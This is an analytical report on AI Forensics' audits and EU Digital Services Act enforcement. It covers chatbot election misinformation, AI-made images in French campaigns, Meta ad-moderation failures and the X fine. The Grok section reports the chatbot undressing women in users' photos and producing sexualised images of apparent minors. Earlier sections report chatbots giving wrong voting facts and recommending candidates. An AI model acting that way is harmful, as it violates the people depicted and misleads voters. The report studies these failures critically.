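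In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models before the US midterm elections. It judged that 12% of answers to general questions in English could mislead a voter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR, reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates. The story drew on a study of seven chatbots, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the study's October figures. Overall, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter. About a third of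 Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

These studies used different questions, chatbot versions and definitions of an error. An incomplete list of candidates can count as an error in one study but not in another. The Bing Chat figure is not the error rate of today's chatbots, but the problem that AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch identified in 2023 remains.

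### AI-made images in French campaigns

AI Forensics also studied how political parties use generative AI. *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024) examined the official websites and social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024. This period covered the European elections and most of the campaign for the first round of the parliamentary elections that followed.

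The team first looked for suspicious images by eye, using a written guide to the typical flaws of AI-made pictures. Three investigators assessed the images independently and discussed the borderline cases. The team then ran each image through two detection tools, InVID and TrueMedia, and through Google Lens, which finds earlier copies of a picture. It counted an image only if the results from all three tools supported the investigators' judgement.

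This produced 51 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, containing 25 different images. Reconquête, a far-right party, published 33 of them, eleven on each platform. Les Patriotes, which wants France to leave the EU, published nine, the far-right Rassemblement National seven, and L'Alliance Rurale and the Union des Démocrates et Indépendants one each. Most of the images attacked immigration or the EU. Les Patriotes mostly reposted pictures made by supporters, while the other two far-right parties used them in their own branded campaigns.

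Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the 51 posts as AI-generated. Parties had agreed to label such content under a voluntary code of conduct for the European elections. Euronews (2024) noted that Google, Meta and TikTok had signed an industry accord on deceptive AI content that February.

The count is probably too low, because the researchers left out images they suspected but couldn't prove were AI-made. Romano told Euronews that it was "just the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible but goes beyond the data. The study also doesn't show how much of the parties' material was AI-made, because it gives no total number of posts. Some of the counted images could have been misidentified, since detection tools are unreliable and Google Lens can't establish how a picture was made. A few errors would hardly change the result on labels, though, because none of the posts had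 a label.

AI Forensics repeated the exercise for the French municipal elections of 2026. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that most AI-made content still had no label, even when it carried a digital watermark such as Google's SynthID. The platforms' failure to label watermarked content is harder to excuse, since software can read a watermark without having to guess from how a picture looks. AI Forensics found the heaviest use of AI-made content on "the right and far right", naming Reconquête and Renaissance, although most observers would call Renaissance, President Macron's party, centrist.

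### Grok's images on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. Anyone who mentions the account in a reply can ask it to alter a photo that someone else has posted, and Grok publishes the result. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to put women into bikinis or remove their clothes.

For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images Grok had made. Bouchaud collected them on 2 January 2026, and all came from the eight days to 1 January. Bouchaud did not select either set by content. A Gemini model labelled whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

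The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reported that the proportions held. In a sample that small, chance could move a figure near 50% by about ten percentage points either way, so the check rules out a large error by the model but not a moderate one.

Bouchaud didn't measure how many of the images were photos of people whom Grok had undressed, though some press reports cited the 53% as showing that half were. The model analysed only the finished pictures, so the results don't show what someone had been wearing in the original, whether they had consented or even whether they were real. Undressing does seem to have been common, because "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most frequent words in the requests.

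The model classified someone as looking 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400. Bouchaud went through these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Those 30 images are serious, but the 2% covers every image in which someone looked 18 or younger to the model, whether or not it was sexualised.

AI Forensics was less careful in a policy brief later that month, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The brief describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, whereas the first report had put the share at "at least a quarter". The brief also states that 83% of the people making requests appeared male, but that figure comes only from users with a visible face in their profile picture or a recognisable first name, and each of those groups was less than a third of the total.

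Two larger counts followed. In a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH extrapolated from this sample to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made. For *The New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) examined 525,000 images using AI models and some manual checks. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, they estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

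The three results are closer than they look, because the studies counted different things. CCDH counted men, women and children, and included sexual poses as well as revealing clothes, so its share should be the highest. The newspaper counted only women. Women made up 81% of Bouchaud's 53%, so about 43% of the images in that sample showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. However, all three studies used AI to classify the images, and they covered different days. Grok made about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, so Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the peak.

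X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. By 13–14 January, AI Forensics found minimal attire in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X, so the fall had begun before the announcement could have had much effect. Earlier, unannounced safeguards may explain it, or paying users may have asked for different pictures. The brief doesn't give the size of the later sample.

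The restrictions left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had not extended the new rules to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. On 20 January, AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of individuals from Grok. By then several governments had opened investigations. The app and website raised a further legal difficulty because the DSA covered X but not Grok's separate services.

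## Advertising audits and the enforcement of the Digital Services Act

AI Forensics usually has to collect its own data to study feeds and chatbots, but companies must publish some of their advertising data. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large services to keep a public, searchable ad repository, which researchers can use to check whether a company enforces its own advertising rules.

### From an ad archive to evidence

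Meta opened a library of political ads in 2018 and in August 2023 extended it to every ad aimed at people in the EU. By early 2024 it held more than 240 million ads. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin used the library in *No Embargo In Sight* to test Meta's policy on political advertising. Advertisers must declare ads about elections, politicians or social issues, and the declared ads then carry a "paid by" label. Meta can also classify an undeclared ad as political.

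The researchers studied 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. There were too many to read, so they labelled just over 3,000 ads by hand, in 14 languages, and trained a language model to recognise political ads from their text. The model had an F1 score of 0.88 on labelled ads it had not seen. This score combines the share of flagged ads that are political with the share of political ads that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

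By this method, advertisers had failed to declare 66% of political ads, and Meta caught fewer than 5% of the undeclared ones. It did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8%, compared with 3.9% in Hungary. The team also checked 100 ads per country that Meta had classified as political. About 60% fell outside Meta's own definition, even though the team gave Meta the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, on a 2022 audit of Facebook, also describes both missed political ads and ads wrongly classified as political.

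The 5% figure is less certain than the 60%, because it depends on the model. Bouchaud said in CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024) that only about 2% of the ads were political, and it is hard to count anything so rare automatically. If 1,000 ads include 20 political ones, a model that finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 will also flag about 20 ordinary ads, so more than half of its results will be wrong. Such mistakes would make Meta look worse, since it has no reason to label ordinary ads as political. The F1 score doesn't show how common these mistakes were, because the team's test ads included far more political material than a normal sample.

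*Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) later estimated that Meta caught 7.7% of undeclared political ads. The exact number depends on the method, but in both estimates Meta missed more than nine in ten. Meta caught only 16.3% of the 293 undeclared political ads that named President Macron, even though these were easy to identify as political.

Bouchaud built the model alone in a month and concluded that Meta could do the same if it wanted to. This is a fair point about ads that name a president, but it is less convincing for other ads, because Meta's false alarms would block legitimate ads, while a researcher's don't affect advertisers.

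### Doppelganger on Facebook

To find coordinated campaigns, the team's software compared the ads and linked any two that were near copies, rewordings or translations of each other. If ad A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, even if A and C looked quite different. The researchers then looked for groups in which many pages ran the same material.

One network promoted cryptocurrency scams, and Meta had acted on fewer than 0.1% of that network's ads. Another matched Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation known for fake copies of newspaper websites. EU DisinfoLab had exposed Doppelganger in September 2022, and Meta attributed it to two Russian companies, which the EU sanctioned in July 2023.

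Bouchaud and colleagues found 3,826 ads from this network aimed at France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab had counted 563 in a slightly shorter period. The ads followed the news closely. Two days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the network claimed that Ukraine's president had embezzled weapons that were then used against Israelis.

Meta acted on fewer than 20% of the ads, and often late. It did better with ads that mentioned Israel, catching 23% of them in France, but by then these had reached about 385,000 French accounts.

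The study's best-known figure is a reach of more than 38 million accounts. AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), the project's web page, calls them "users" and says they are in four countries, whereas the full report lists only France and Germany. More importantly, the figure is the sum of each ad's reach, so someone who saw ten of the ads is counted ten times, and the number of different people could be far smaller. The daily averages of about 139,000 accounts in France and 37,000 in Germany give a better sense of scale.

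The campaign continued until the European elections. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads*, produced with AI Forensics, identified at least 275 more ads between 1 and 27 May 2024. Their combined reach was about 3.1 million, nearly half of it in Italy, which the campaign had not targeted before. The researchers searched for keywords such as "Ukraine", so they will have missed some ads.

CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) later drew on a leak from the Social Design Agency, one of the two sanctioned companies. It combined 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool with more than 8,000 ads that researchers had already detected, and estimated that Meta had earned at least $338,000 from the company's ads in the EU after the sanctions. The leak greatly strengthens the attribution to Russia. It also suggests that few people responded, since the estimated 123,000 clicks average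 about 15 per ad.

Meta had called Doppelganger the "most aggressively persistent" covert operation from Russia. In May 2024 it added that the operation was "crude and largely ineffective in building authentic audiences", according to Dawn (2024). This doesn't contradict AI Forensics, because an advertiser can pay to reach people without building a following, and reaching people doesn't prove that they were persuaded.

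Meta has since banned political ads in the EU, but it still has to recognise them. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* describes a check of 181 ads, of which Meta removed only 19 as political. Most of the others promoted things like surveys and local events and avoided party branding.

### Pornographic ads and ordinary posts

AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) compared Meta's treatment of advertisers with its treatment of ordinary users. The researchers found more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved over the previous year. When they uploaded many of the same images as normal posts on Facebook and Instagram, Meta quickly removed them.

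Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025) adds that the ads appeared at least 8.2 million times in the EU. They mainly targeted middle-aged and older men and promoted dubious sexual enhancement products and dating sites. Some used an AI imitation of the actor Vincent Cassel's voice. Meta replied that it bans nudity in ads and posts, that it was removing the ads it had been shown, and that "bad actors are constantly evolving their tactics".

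That reply doesn't explain why the same picture passed as an ad and failed as a post. The comparison is stronger evidence than the count because it tests the same image both ways. However, the posts came after the ads, so Meta's software might have learned to recognise some of the images in between. A fairer test would submit a new image both ways on the same day, but that would require the researchers to buy pornographic ads. The study also can't show what share of such ads Meta stops, because rejected ads never run.

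Other auditors still find similar problems. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads in 2026 for tools that undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them.

### What the law requires and what researchers can get

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA concern how a service assesses and reduces systemic risks, so a bad ad is not in itself a breach. Evidence that Meta missed the same network for months is relevant because it suggests that Meta's measures to reduce those risks didn't work. Bouchaud and colleagues asked the Commission to open a case against Meta on this ground.

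The researchers also thanked Meta for its "diligent implementation" of the ad repository, without which they couldn't have done the study. X's repository did not include the content of the ads, so nobody could audit X in the same way. The company that publishes the most data gives its critics the most material, so unless regulators punish poor repositories, a company is better off with a bad one.

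Article 40 gives researchers two further routes to data, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Article 40(12), in force since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers apply to the company and don't need to belong to a university or live in the EU. Article 40(4), which took full effect only in October 2025, covers data that is not public. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must meet stricter conditions.

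The second route could fill the largest gap in AI Forensics' work, because internal data might show how many different people saw a campaign, or what a company knew about it. The first route, under Article 40(12), mainly offers scale, and it has worked badly at X. For five months after the article took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time.

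AI Forensics has good reasons to keep scraping. Some of the systems it studies offer researchers no official access to data. Where access exists, applying for it takes time, whereas AI Forensics published its first Grok results three days after Bouchaud collected the data. Scraping also lets researchers check official data for gaps, as Tracking Exposed did with YouTube's API.

In its decision against X, the Commission took the view that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping public data, and that the researchers don't need permission first. X may still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they qualify.

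### Proceedings against Meta and TikTok

To enforce these duties, the Commission opens formal proceedings, gathers evidence and may publish preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whose research it used.

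AI Forensics published its Meta study on 17 April 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April, partly over political ads and disinformation. Bouchaud told CNRS News that he had informed the Commission of his findings. The study may have strengthened a case that was already under way, since thirteen days is a short time to prepare one of this size and other groups had been reporting on Doppelganger since 2022. Euronews' *An EU Commission probe into Facebook and Instagram's handling* (2024) reported Meta's response that it had a "well-established process for identifying and mitigating risks".

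On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings in the same case, this time about scams. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, and Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted them in bulk. AI Forensics had described a network of this kind in 2024. The Commission cited "publicly available external evidence" and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, but it didn't name any outside organisation, and its findings didn't deal with Doppelganger.

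The link is weaker still for TikTok. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll made the app addictive. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. In November the Commission turned to the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026). AI Forensics had examined the same effect with Amnesty International in 2023, but that doesn't show that the Commission relied on their work.

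### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) lists three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, its ad repository was opaque and unreliable, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The checkmarks accounted for €45 million and data access for €40 million, which leaves €35 million for the repository.

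AI Forensics has a better claim to have contributed here. It supplied the evidence that Faddoul mentioned to Ströbele Romero, and it had complained publicly about X's repository in April 2024, three months before the Commission's preliminary findings. It is harder to say how much its evidence mattered, because the Commission also drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts.

MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches. X is still fighting the fine at the EU's General Court. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that case, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision.

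### The Grok investigations

The order of events matters most in the Grok case, because several authorities acted within days of each other. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, after two members of parliament raised the matter. AI Forensics' first report appeared on 5 January, so it can't have prompted the French inquiry. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. California's attorney general followed on 14 January, and the Commission announced its own formal investigation later that month.

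AI Forensics did supply material to some of these authorities. It examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed people who might have been minors. AI Forensics passed these findings to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation with special status under the DSA for reporting child abuse material. Faddoul said his team was also working with regulators in Australia, Britain and California. All of this comes from the organisation's own statements, which show that it had contact with the regulators but not that it influenced them.

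In January 2026 AI Forensics also argued that the DSA left a loophole because it did not cover Grok's own website and app. X had to assess the risks of the Grok features on its platform, but pressure on X could move the abuse elsewhere. The organisation wanted the Commission to make AI companies jointly responsible when they build their models into very large platforms. It also suggested using the EU's AI Act, since xAI had signed a voluntary code that commits it to identifying such risks.

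In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the legal and technical ties between X and the three variants of Grok. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have covered it in its risk reports. None of X's three annual reports did. If the Commission agrees with her, X would be responsible under the DSA for more of Grok than AI Forensics assumed, although Grok's website and app would not automatically have their own DSA duties. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026.

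An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week. It narrows the gap for this kind of abuse because it applies to the tool wherever people use it. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

### Who released the X decision

Faddoul said that once his team has submitted evidence for such cases, it learns only that the Commission has received it. The team doesn't know what a case contains or when a decision will come. He accepts some of this secrecy because knowing less gives his staff some protection, but he objects to political leaders who weigh enforcement against relations with Washington while insisting that European law is not negotiable. A small organisation also can't do unpaid work for regulators systematically.

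He blamed the US Justice Department for leaking the X file, but the records indicate that Congress released it. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*, report that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee obtained the document by subpoena and published it. The document, released on 28 January 2026, was the 183-page decision, not the whole investigative file. Marsh and Seiling describe it as "inconsistently redacted".

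His complaint is just as serious after the correction. The same committee also published personal information about EU staff in a report on the DSA, and in May the Commission considered a privacy complaint about it, according to MLex's *European Commission considers privacy complaint against US House anti-DSA report* (2026). After the fine, Musk had threatened a response "against the individuals who took this action against me". Two weeks later the US government announced visa restrictions on former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four disinformation researchers.

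### Censorship and legal protection

The House Republicans said the Commission had fined X for "defending free speech". They argue more broadly in the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) that the Commission pressed platforms to change their moderation rules in more than 100 closed meetings since 2020. Because platforms often apply the same rules worldwide, this would also restrict what Americans can say.

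This account of the X fine is wrong. Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision* sets out the breaches, and X could fix all of them without removing a post. An ad archive and researcher access to public data give people more information about speech on the platform.

The objection is stronger against Articles 34 and 35. When a regulator can fine a company for doing too little about disinformation, the company may find it safest to remove lawful posts too. Supporters of the DSA answer that the law is neutral about content and gives users rights to challenge moderation, but those rights help only after the company has acted. AI Forensics' cases mostly avoid the hardest questions about lawful speech. Doppelganger was undisclosed paid advertising by a sanctioned company, and few people would defend sexual images made without consent. Faddoul noted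 that regulators favour subjects with broad political agreement, while climate disinformation has become a lower priority.

Unless the General Court overturns it, the Commission's position on scraping removes one ground on which a platform could sue researchers in Europe. It doesn't protect them from harassment, American visa bans or lawsuits in other countries. Faddoul's proposed safe harbour would add institutional support when foreign governments or companies attack researchers for work that European regulators rely on.
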